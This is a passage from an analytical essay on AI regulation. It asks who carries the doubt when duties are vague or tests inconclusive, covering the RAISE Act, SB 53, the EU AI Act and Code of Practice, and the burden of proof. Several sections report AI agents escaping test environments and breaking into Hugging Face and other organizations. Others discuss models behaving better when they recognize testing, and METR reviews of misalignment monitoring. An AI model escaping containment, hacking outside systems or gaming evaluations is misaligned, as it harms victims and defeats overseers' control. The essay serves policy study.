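New York also requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, but it has an agency, the Department of Financial Services, that could deal with unclear ones before a dispute. The department might use its rulemaking power under the RAISE Act to make developers define the terms that trigger their safeguards. It could ask how a company would test for long-range autonomy before the company relied on its model lacking that ability. The act is not yet in force, so it is unknown whether the department will do any of this.

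Penalties in New York can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so a company that has already lost a dispute over its wording has a stronger reason to fix the text. In California, the maximum is the same for every violation.

Illinois will rely on auditors starting in 2028. An auditor examining a developer's safety practices will almost certainly have to ask whether the developer followed its own framework, and therefore decide what the framework means. According to an earlier California State Assembly analysis, a version of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits of companies' compliance with their own protocols, starting in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow. Legislators removed the audit requirement.

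Gallagher notes that no independent body could settle the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex before its release in February 2026. An auditor who had examined the framework earlier might have spotted the unclear sentence and asked OpenAI to fix it. But the developer hires the auditor, which raises the same worry as a legal opinion that a company pays for. Gallagher also objects that an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance with its thinner framework, because the company designed it to be easy to satisfy. A yearly audit may also come months after a release, when people have already been using the model without the disputed safeguard.

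## How does the EU AI Act divide the burden?

EU legislators also wrote duties in open-ended terms, but they expected more detailed documents to clarify them later. A developer that follows one of these documents gets some protection if a regulator interprets the Act differently. Technical standards give the strongest protection, but most of them are late.

### The presumption of conformity

The systems the Act classes as high-risk include software that ranks job applicants. Article 15 requires such a system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and Article 9 requires its developer to reduce the risks to an "acceptable" level. Neither article gives a number. A developer whose software agrees with an experienced recruiter 95 times out of 100 cannot tell from the Act whether that is accurate enough.

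EU product law has dealt with unclear rules for decades by leaving technical detail to *harmonised standards*, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, authorities must presume that a system meeting a harmonised standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers (the *presumption of conformity*). The developer still has to show that it met the standard, but it no longer has to argue over what "appropriate" means. An authority that thinks the system falls short of the legal requirements has to make that case itself.

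The presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements that the standard covers. If a standard covers accuracy but omits bias, the developer has to work out for itself what the Act requires on bias. Standards can also be unclear. The Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction* (2016) that it may interpret them, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published a reference to it.

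Publication in the EU's Official Journal is the last of many steps. Two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, draft a standard in a joint committee, invite comments (the enquiry), and normally hold a formal vote. After they publish the standard, Commission officials check whether it accurately reflects the Act. According to the European Commission, the presumption of conformity applies only once a reference to the standard appears in the Official Journal. A developer that follows the standard before then may be acting sensibly, but does not get the presumption.

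According to a timeline from the Council of the EU, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, over a year before the Act was published in the Official Journal, and wanted them by April 2025. The committee did not have mature drafts until late 2025. A second request moved the deadline to August 2026, the month the high-risk duties were due to start, so companies would have had no time to apply the standards even if the committee had met that deadline.

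To speed up their work, the standards bodies may now skip the formal vote on a draft if the enquiry goes well, a measure that CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes as "exceptional and temporary". If they do, they leave comments from the enquiry for the next version. Companies could therefore gain the presumption of conformity from a text that still contains a gap someone pointed out in the draft.

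By late 2026 only some of the standards were in place. CEN and CENELEC adopted a standard on quality management in July, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. But CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), which should help developers with Article 9, was still a draft out for comment in May. A company could get the presumption of conformity for how it organizes its internal controls but have no official help on how much risk is acceptable, which is probably the harder question.

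### Who pays for the delay?

If the high-risk duties had started on time, developers would have had to interpret the Act without standards and risk a penalty for getting it wrong. The Act's one alternative was Article 41, which lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" when the standards bodies miss their deadline, and these create the same presumption. Legislators instead postponed the duties through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus.

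The amendment delays the duties by sixteen months for stand-alone systems used in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, Cooley notes, six days before the duties were due to start.

The people these systems assess bear most of the burden of this delay. Suppose that screening software wrongly rejects a job applicant in early 2027. On the original timetable, its developer would already have had to assess the risks, check the training data and make human oversight possible. Many developers would have done this imperfectly because the wording is vague, but the applicant would still have been better off than without these safeguards. She can rely on data protection and discrimination law, though those laws mostly help after the rejection. She also had no say in how long the standards took.

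The delay also hurt some developers. A company that prepared on time paid for the work sixteen months early and may have to redo part of it when the standards appear. A competitor that ignored the deadline saved money, so companies will probably take the next one a little less seriously.

The applicant may lose less than it seems, because many countries were not ready to enforce the rules anyway. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single contact point, though the deadline was August 2025.

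The Commission's original Omnibus proposal, in November 2025, would have started the duties some months after the Commission confirmed that standards or similar help were available, and no later than fixed dates in 2027 and 2028. Legislators kept only the fixed dates. Under the proposal, the public would have borne further delays in the standards by waiting, until the last date if necessary, for the duties to apply. Under the fixed dates, a developer that still has no risk management standard in December 2027 will have to interpret Article 9 on its own, unless legislators postpone the duties again.

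### What the Code of Practice gives a developer

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025 but have no harmonised standard. If a model poses systemic risk, Article 55 requires its developer to "assess and mitigate" that risk and to ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. Until a standard exists, the Act lets developers rely on a code of practice to show that they comply.

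Independent experts wrote the current Code after consulting companies and others, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 21 companies have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

The Commission promises developers who sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* "more legal certainty" than those who prove compliance in other ways. But under the Code's safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, signatories accept that following the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. The Commission could still find a breach even if a developer carried out every measure in the Code. The law would require the Commission to start by assuming compliance if the developer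 followed a harmonised standard, whereas the Code only gives the developer a recognized way to argue that it complies.

The difference may be small for fines. The Commission can fine a developer only for an intentional or negligent breach, and it would struggle to call a company negligent for following a document that the Commission had endorsed as adequate. A national authority's decision did not protect the freight companies in Schenker's case, but here the endorsement comes from the body that imposes the fines. Article 101 also requires the Commission to take a developer's commitments under a code into account when it sets the amount. However, nothing in the Code prevents the Commission from ordering a signatory to do more in future. A signatory is then in roughly General Electric's position, safe from a fine for past conduct but bound by the regulator's reading from then on.

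A developer that does not sign the Code of Practice must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance, as xAI must for transparency and copyright. It has to persuade the Commission that its reading of the Act is correct and that its measures comply. So it bears the burden of interpreting the Act and, in effect, the burden of proof.

Meta rejected the Code. In July 2025 Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, complained that the Code "introduces a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and goes beyond the Act. The Code does add vague terms of its own, such as "materially undermined", but a developer that rejects it is left with the few lines of Article 55, which are vaguer still. Meta's decision makes more sense if the company expected the Code to require more than a court would, and preferred to argue about the shorter text.

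Signatories can also lose some of the Code's protection by replacing its measures with better ones. Samwald and colleagues included a recital (an introductory clause) on developers who achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. Signatories agree that such methods merit "consideration for wider adoption", but they have no promise that the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, will accept them as compliance. A signatory that departs from a measure for good reasons may have to justify itself much as xAI does.

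### Reading the Code by its purpose

Signatories to the Code's safety chapter agree to interpret every commitment and measure in light of one objective, assessing and mitigating systemic risk. They also accept that interpreting them by purpose is especially important because AI develops so fast. Both Article 1 of the Act and the Code's general aims include support for innovation, but the interpretation clause doesn't mention it, so a signatory arguing for a less demanding reading will usually lose a close case.

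For example, signatories must reassess their safety frameworks if they have reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined them. The Code's examples include serious incidents and near misses involving "their models or similar models". Read in light of its purpose, this measure would probably require Google to reassess its framework after OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face if the incident cast real doubt on Google's own safeguards. The measure is meant to make developers learn from failures, and a containment failure at one company is relevant to any company testing models of comparable ability. Google could still argue that its models are not "similar", because it trained them differently and tests them in another environment.

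The clause is less strict about which risks a developer must consider. The Code requires every signatory to examine four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, using an appendix that describes them in general terms. If the appendix is unclear, they must read it "in good faith", considering the likelihood and severity of harm and the Act's definition of systemic risk.

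Suppose a chatbot leaves many of its users emotionally dependent on it. It is debatable whether this is a systemic risk. If the developer left the risk out after weighing the evidence honestly and writing down its reasons, it would have a decent answer to the AI Office, even if the office would have included the risk. It would not have a decent answer if it left the risk out because the appendix did not use the word "dependence".

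Signing the Code is therefore a concession. Outside experts drafted the text, so a company accused of breaching it might otherwise have argued, as under *contra proferentem*, that it should not lose over unclear wording it did not write. A signatory has agreed in advance to a different rule. Companies like Meta, which did not sign, have made no such concession, though the Court of Justice would still interpret the Act in light of its purposes, which include innovation.

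The clause covers the Code's wording but not the wording of a company's own framework, which caused the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. But the Code does let the regulator see that text before the model is released. A signatory must settle its framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market, and must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of doing so. The office should then have at least a week to ask what a phrase like "in conjunction with" means. That isn't long, and the office doesn't have to ask.

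### Is a security breach a "serious incident"?

Article 55 also requires developers of systemic-risk models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. The Act defines these as incidents or malfunctions of an AI system that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

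Suppose thieves copy the weights of a frontier model from its developer's servers, and nobody has used them yet. The developer has a good argument that it need not report the theft. Nobody has been injured and no infrastructure has failed. The developer still has its own copy of the model, so the theft is hard to call "serious harm to property." The failure was in the company's security, which is not an AI system.

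The AI Office could argue that "indirectly" covers harm that will follow when the thieves use the model. That reading is strained, because the definition seems to require that the harm has occurred, but it has a sensible purpose. If the duty to report begins only when somebody attacks a hospital with the stolen model, the report will arrive too late to be much use. A court that reads laws by their purpose might be tempted to accept this reading, but it should hesitate to uphold a fine based on it.

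The Commission's guidance does not settle the question. Its September 2025 draft guidelines on serious incidents interpret "indirectly" broadly. In one example, an AI system misreads a medical scan and a doctor then makes the wrong diagnosis. But those guidelines are for high-risk systems, and the example ends with harm to a patient. Guidelines also do not bind the courts, so a developer that relied on them would get little more than evidence of its good faith.

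The Code settles this question for signatories. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach, expressly including the theft of weights, within five days of learning that their model was involved. OpenAI, a signatory, would have to report such a theft to keep its commitments, while Meta, which has not signed, could argue that it had no duty to do so. Signatories also agree that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing", which makes reporting less risky in doubtful cases, though the AI Office can still follow up with awkward questions.

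An attack *by* a model fits the Act's definition somewhat better. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, they were acting as agents with access to software tools, so they were arguably an AI system, and they had malfunctioned in the ordinary sense of the word. It is unclear whether stolen credentials and a disrupted company amount to serious harm to property. This matters less under the Code, because its reporting duty covers cyberattacks as such.

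California officials decided that the same incident fell below the reporting threshold in SB 53. According to Gao, Brando Benifei, who led work on the AI Act in the European Parliament, said the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. If that is accurate, the officials responsible for supervising OpenAI's models found out when the public did, and OpenAI could use the unclear definition to argue that not telling them sooner was lawful.

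### From dialogue to fines

For the first year, the AI Office could not enforce any of these duties. It gathered information and held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers about how to assess and reduce risk. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice" and expects them to intensify.

Dialogue is an easy way to resolve an unclear duty, because a developer can find out what the AI Office expects before anyone accuses it of a breach. But other developers may not hear the answer. The Code's signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help companies apply the Code consistently. The taskforce could spread the answers among signatories, but developers who haven't signed would still have to guess.

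Since 2 August 2026 the office has had formal powers to use when dialogue is not enough. It can demand documents and access to a model, require a developer to reduce a risk, and in serious cases have a model withdrawn from the market. The law firm Wilson Sonsini gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined €1.2 billion, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation.

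A company can also be fined for ignoring a request for information or answering it inaccurately, even if its model complies with the Act. A developer that thinks the Act does not apply to it would therefore be unwise to ignore a request.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler represents model developers in the EU and describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, said some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. This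 gives companies a reason to talk to the regulator early, whereas under the American test for fair notice a company sometimes does better by not asking.

### The first cases and the research exemption

The first dispute about the Act's meaning arose over the summer's AI escapes. According to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026), the Commission was in talks with both companies by 1 August, the day before its powers under the Act began. The talks followed an attack on Hugging Face and a disclosure by Anthropic that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and broken into three organizations. Both companies volunteered documents. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen said that the first round of requests to leading developers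 asked, among other things, whether their models run in environments they cannot break out of.

In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson's reply that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers.

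The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and both escapes happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers them. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays two positions from that article. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to testing, and thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a developer had put an escaped agent into service. An anonymous Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

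Scannell's reading seems to fit the Act's wording better. The Act's duties depend on a developer placing a model on the market or putting a system into service, both of which a developer decides to do. Nobody at OpenAI decided to supply a model to Hugging Face. The comparison with a virus is a good argument for having a law about escapes, but a weaker argument that this law already covers them.

The Commission could also argue that if any of the models was already on sale in the EU, the exemption for work before release would help its developer much less, and OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol alongside an unreleased model. The Act still covers AI systems that are merely used to conduct research, according to its recital on research, which the AI Act Explorer reproduces. On that basis, the Act might cover a model that a laboratory uses every day to write code, but probably not a model undergoing a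 test. OpenAI and Anthropic also signed the Code, whose signatories recognize that they should manage risk during development as well as after release. The Code cannot extend the Act to conduct that the Act exempts, but a company that signed it will find it awkward to argue that its testing should not concern the Commission.

If the Commission loses, people in the EU will bear the risk of further escapes until legislators amend the Act. If it wins, the companies will have learned only afterwards that the Act covered testing in their laboratories. A large fine would be hard to reconcile with the principle of legal certainty, since specialists disagreed about the exemption and a competent lawyer might have advised that testing was exempt. A symbolic fine, like the one in the first case against AC-Treuhand, would settle the exemption's meaning for every developer at little cost to the first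 two.

### Do developers write the rules that bind them?

Critics can object that these arrangements let companies decide what the law requires of them. Signatories to the Code commit to a "state-of-the-art" safety framework, and the state of the art is largely whatever the leading developers do. Each signatory also sets its own risk tiers, explains which it considers acceptable and describes the safeguards for each. Companies help to draft harmonised standards too. According to the Council of the EU, the standards committee has set up a special group to help all interested parties take part, which suggests that broad participation needed support. A developer that sets its own criteria can resolve an unclear point in its own favor and then meet those criteria.

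The usual argument for leaving safety methods to developers is that nobody else knows enough. Developers have the models, the test results and most of the people who understand them. Samwald and colleagues call the search for effective safety methods "an evolving challenge", and a law that fixed the methods in 2023 would probably have included some bad ones. The AI Office is also small for the job. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that 40 people there work on AI safety.

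This reply is convincing about who should propose the measures, but much less so about who should decide whether they are adequate. A company can know how its model behaves without knowing how much risk the public ought to accept, and a company racing its competitors has reasons to judge its own measures leniently. The state of the art can also be poor across the whole industry. According to Bot Mutiny, the independent experts who advise the Commission warned Virkkunen in October that leading laboratories were investing in ever more powerful models with inadequate security and safety practices, and that many incidents may go unreported.

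The Act and the Code leave the final decision with public bodies. Commission officials review a standard before it creates any presumption of conformity, and signatories must justify their risk tiers to the AI Office, which can reject the justification. The office has refused to accept documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered, an early sign that it will use this power. It is less certain that the office can judge a risk tier on its merits, because it has few specialists and most of the evidence comes from the company under review.

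Outside information would help with that. Gao reports that the Commission has opened separate channels for complaints from the public, for companies that build on other developers' models, and for whistleblowers. The whistleblower channel may be the most useful for unclear duties, because an employee can reveal that a company interprets a term one way in its reports to the AI Office and another way in its engineering documents.

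## Who should carry the doubt when tests cannot settle whether a model is safe?

Even a perfectly clear rule would leave some cases open. Suppose a law banned any model that gives users a workable recipe for a nerve agent more than once in 10,000 requests, and everybody agreed on what counts as workable. A developer and a regulator could still disagree about whether a particular model broke the law, because they can only estimate its failure rate from tests. If the tests don't settle the question, the party with the burden of proof loses.

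### Precaution, weak and strong

The *precautionary principle* holds that protective action need not wait for full scientific proof of harm. Some versions demand much more than others. At the 1992 Rio Earth Summit, governments agreed on a weak version, which says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This version neither obliges governments to act nor changes who bears the burden of proof.

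In 1998 a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners adopted a strong version of the precautionary principle at Wingspread, a conference center in Wisconsin. They called for precautions against threats to health or the environment even without full proof of cause and effect, and they put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Applied to AI, the weak version would let a legislature require safeguards against biological attacks planned with a model before anyone had carried one out. The strong version would keep a model off the market until its developer had shown it was safe.

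The European Commission took a middle position in a communication of February 2000. It said officials may invoke the precautionary principle when a scientific evaluation has identified a possible danger but cannot determine the risk with enough certainty. Their measures should be proportionate, consistent with the treatment of similar risks, and open to revision as evidence comes in. Officials should also compare the costs and benefits of acting with those of doing nothing. The Commission noted that some laws already treat products such as medicines and pesticides as dangerous until a business shows otherwise. It accepted that authorities might put the burden of proof on producers in other cases, but did not want to make that a general rule.

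In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), an EU court considered how much evidence of risk is enough to justify a ban. Pfizer was the world's only producer of virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers mixed into feed to make animals grow faster. Officials feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria in people, making related drugs that hospitals needed less effective. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition saw no immediate risk to public health, but the Council of the EU banned the additive in 1998, and Pfizer sued.

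The court ruled against Pfizer. It held that authorities may not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk, but need not wait until the danger is fully apparent. They must assess the risk using the best data available, and they may depart from their advisers' opinion if they give reasons of comparable scientific weight. The judges looked only for manifest errors and did not decide the science themselves. Under this test, the AI Office could probably restrict a model if a controlled trial had found that it helped novices plan a biological attack, even if nobody knew whether they could carry out the plan. It could hardly do so just because some later model might help them.

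### Medicines and ordinary products

A medicine's maker has to show that its benefits outweigh its risks before anyone may sell it, so thin evidence keeps the medicine off the market. The importance of this default became clear in the United States after the company William S. Merrell applied in September 1960 to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Under the law of the time, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept finding the safety data incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. She doubted that the company had shown the drug to be safe, though she did not know that it caused severe birth defects. Reports of the defects arrived from Germany in late 1961, and Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962. Congress then abolished automatic approval.

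Most products reach the market without anyone's permission, and an authority that wants to remove one has to prove that it is dangerous. In 1982 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission banned a foam insulation from homes and schools because it gave off formaldehyde, which had caused cancer in rats. A federal appeals court set the ban aside in *Gulf South Insulation v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983), even though nobody had shown that the foam was safe. The judges thought that one experiment on about 240 rats was too small to support the agency's precise estimate of residents' cancer risk. They also objected that many of the homes where the agency had measured formaldehyde belonged to people who had complained about it.

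Each default tends to produce a different mistake. The rule for medicines sometimes keeps a good drug from patients who would have lived longer with it, and these patients are hard to identify. Under the rule for ordinary products, a dangerous product sometimes stays on sale until enough people have been hurt to show that it is dangerous.

An advanced AI model resembles a medicine in some respects. Buyers cannot judge its dangers for themselves, and the harm may be severe. The harm may also fall on people who never used the model, which strengthens the case for making the developer prove safety. But regulators approve a medicine for a stated condition, based on a type of trial that scientists have refined for decades. A general-purpose model has no single intended use and no agreed equivalent of the clinical trial. If the law required proof of safety and no accepted method could supply it,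 the requirement would amount to a ban. California's SB 53 stays close to the rule for ordinary products, since developers must publish their frameworks and reports but do not need approval to release a model.

### What 3,000 clean tests can prove

Suppose the developer in the nerve agent example asks its model for a recipe 3,000 times, in 3,000 independent tests, and never gets a workable one. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of a clean run of *n* tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, statisticians commonly set this probability to 5%:

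(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 3,000 clean tests, the limit is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model fails less than once in 1,000 requests, but not that it fails less than once in 10,000, as the law requires. A model that failed once in 5,000 requests, twice the legal limit, would get through 3,000 tests without a failure about 55% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the model meets the legal limit, the developer would need about 30,000 clean tests.

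The regulator is no better off. The clean run does not show that the model exceeds the limit, and even a single failure would not show it, because a model exactly at the limit would fail at least once in 3,000 tests about 26% of the time. Two failures would be stronger evidence, since a model at the limit would produce two or more only about 4% of the time. If a court demanded 95% confidence from whichever party had the burden of proof, the results would be these:

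| Test result | Winner if the developer must prove the model meets the limit | Winner if the regulator must prove the model exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 tests, no failures | Regulator | Developer |
| 3,000 tests, one failure | Regulator | Developer |
| 3,000 tests, two failures | Regulator | Regulator |
| 30,000 tests, no failures | Developer | Developer |

In the top two rows, the outcome depends only on who bears the burden of proof. That outcome also matters to the public, because a model at 1 in 1,000 would produce 1,000 recipes per million such requests, compared with 100 for a model at the legal limit.

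Courts do not normally require 95% confidence. In most civil cases, a party has to show only that its claim is more likely than not. Lowering the confidence level to 50% would reduce the number of tests, but the developer would still need about 6,900 clean ones. The probability that a claim is true also depends on what people had reason to believe about the model before the tests, so it is not the same as the confidence level.

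The arithmetic also makes the tests look more reliable than they are, because it assumes that they resemble real use. Attackers look for wording that works and then share it, so a rate measured on ordinary prompts may mean little. The model might also recognize that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Tests of ability have a different weakness: one success proves that a model can do something, but any number of failures may only mean that the testers prompted it badly. A developer that had to prove its model *incapable* of something would therefore face a harder task than this example suggests.

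### Ratings on suspicion

Leading developers have sometimes applied stricter safeguards when tests could not settle whether a model was safe. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards in its own policy. These included filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and better protection against theft of the model's weights. The policy called for them once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this. In one trial, people using the model wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons that scored about two and a half times as high as plans by people with only the internet. Anthropic concluded that it could not clearly rule out the risk, which it had been able to do for every earlier model, and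 adopted the safeguards.

OpenAI followed similar reasoning when it rated GPT-5.3-Codex "High" for cybersecurity in February 2026. It identified three skills that each severely harmful cyberattack it studied had required: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It set a threshold on a test for each skill. GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency, but GPT-5.3-Codex met all three thresholds.

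OpenAI considered passing all three tests necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. The exploit tests used pre-scripted attack paths, so they missed much of what makes a real attack campaign work. The simulated networks had no defenders who might notice the intruder, and they contained fewer distractions than real networks. OpenAI gave the model a High rating anyway because it could not rule out that level of ability. It takes a similar approach to some biology tests. If a model refuses to answer, OpenAI counts the refusal as a success when deciding whether the model has crossed a threshold, so that refusals cannot hide a dangerous ability.

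Yet in the same document, OpenAI resolved a similar doubt in its own favor. It could not test robustly for long-range autonomy, and it left out the disputed safeguards against misalignment. A lack of evidence led to more caution about hacking and less about autonomy. Neither choice is absurd, but a company that can choose the default for each risk can choose whichever is less burdensome.

A precautionary rating does not guarantee that the safeguards work, either. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security specialist's commentary on ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers, which screen for dangerous content, had a gap that the company did not notice for eleven months. As a result, Anthropic revised its view of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

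Anthropic and OpenAI have kept different forms of precaution. Anthropic no longer promises to pause, but it publishes periodic risk reports in which it argues for its assessment of the overall level of risk. Its *Risk Report* (2026) includes changes to the thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. According to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly — 10 Aug–14 Aug 2026* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it had paused parts of its Astra model's development after internal tests showed significant progress in coding and cybersecurity. In its headline, X-Risk Daily describes this as crossing the "critical" threshold, the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt.

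SB 53 could make companies less willing to give a model a High rating on suspicion alone. A large developer must follow its own framework, so if the framework requires costly safeguards for models rated High, the rating creates a legal duty that the company could have avoided by waiting for proof. Holden Karnofsky described the same temptation to wait under Anthropic's old voluntary policy. A framework could reduce it by requiring the safeguards whenever the company cannot rule the ability out, because waiting for proof would then not avoid them.

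### The safety margin in the EU's Code

The EU's Code of Practice is more explicit about precaution than any of the American state laws. In recital (g), written by Samwald and colleagues, signatories recognize the important role of the precautionary principle, particularly where scientific data are too scarce or poor for a complete assessment. They also recognize that they should extrapolate from current research and adoption trends when identifying risks. A signatory therefore could not safely ignore a risk that today's models do not pose if the trend suggests that next year's models will pose it.

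In recital (a), signatories accept that they will often need methods as good as the best available, and that a less advanced method is enough only if it can rule out systemic risk conclusively. The recitals contain no separate commitments, but they would help the AI Office argue for a cautious reading of the measures that follow.

The most important of these measures concerns whether a risk is acceptable. A signatory must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, and at least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. When the signatory decides whether the risk is acceptable, it must add a *safety margin* in case the model improves after the assessment, the tests failed to draw out its full abilities, or people get around the safeguards. The signatory may go on developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risk acceptable. If it can foresee that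 the risk will soon become unacceptable, it must act before proceeding.

This puts the burden of proof on the developer, at least at first. The developer cannot release a model merely because nobody has shown it to be dangerous. It has to explain to the AI Office why the risk is acceptable, how large the safety margin is, and under what foreseeable conditions the argument would stop holding. Those conditions are probably the most useful part for regulators, because they give them something specific to watch for after the release.

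But the Code does not put a number on the margin, which need only be "appropriate for the systemic risk". In the nerve agent example, a developer that set its limit at 1 in 10,000 and added a margin of two would need about 60,000 clean tests. With a margin of ten, it would need about 300,000. The AI Office might think the larger margin appropriate while the developer defended the smaller one, and they would be back to arguing about what a word means, in this case "appropriate". The Code turns part of the factual uncertainty into regulatory ambiguity, which the office can at least reduce by publishing examples.

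### Agreement for the wrong reason

Outside reviewers recently tested the safety argument in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from *misaligned* models, those that pursue goals their developers did not intend, was low, up from "very low" in its previous report. It claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing, and very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behavior everywhere without the company knowing. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic claims only that the company would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The conclusion therefore depends much more on the model being weak or well-intentioned than on the company catching a misaligned one.

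Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Based on some examples in the unpublished version of the report, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

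Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic also could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

The review is a real example of the top row of the table. If the law required Anthropic to prove its models were safe from misalignment, this evidence would probably not be enough. If the government had to prove the models were dangerous, it would also fail, because even critical reviewers thought the risk was low. Because the conclusion depends on the models' limited ability, a regulator that accepted it for one model would need a new argument for a more able one.

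METR reached a similar verdict on another section of the report, about models that speed up AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's review of the February report, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), had concluded that the evidence did not adequately support a rating of "very low".

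METR had far more access for the later review, including extensive unpublished data, but this did not remove the doubt. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were uncertain how to combine it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. That is a reasonable motive, but the public therefore has to take the reviewers' word for a good deal.

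Whoever has the burden of proof is likely to find it harder to meet each year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also from METR (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that these abilities are becoming harder to measure as they improve. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests have already saturated, meaning that models score too highly for the tests to distinguish a strong model from a stronger one.

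This strengthens the case for putting more of the burden on developers, who already hold the models and the test results. Requiring developers to prove safety gives them a reason to improve the tests, whereas they gain from weak tests if the regulator has to prove danger.

### Anthropic's bill and Amodei's plan

Anthropic's proposals for federal law divide the burden in different ways. In June 2026 the company published a framework that called for mandatory independent testing of the most powerful models and for government power to block or delay deployments that pose catastrophic risks (Quartz, 2026). The framework left open how sure the government would have to be that a deployment posed such a risk. The bill Anthropic then circulated in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October, was more specific.

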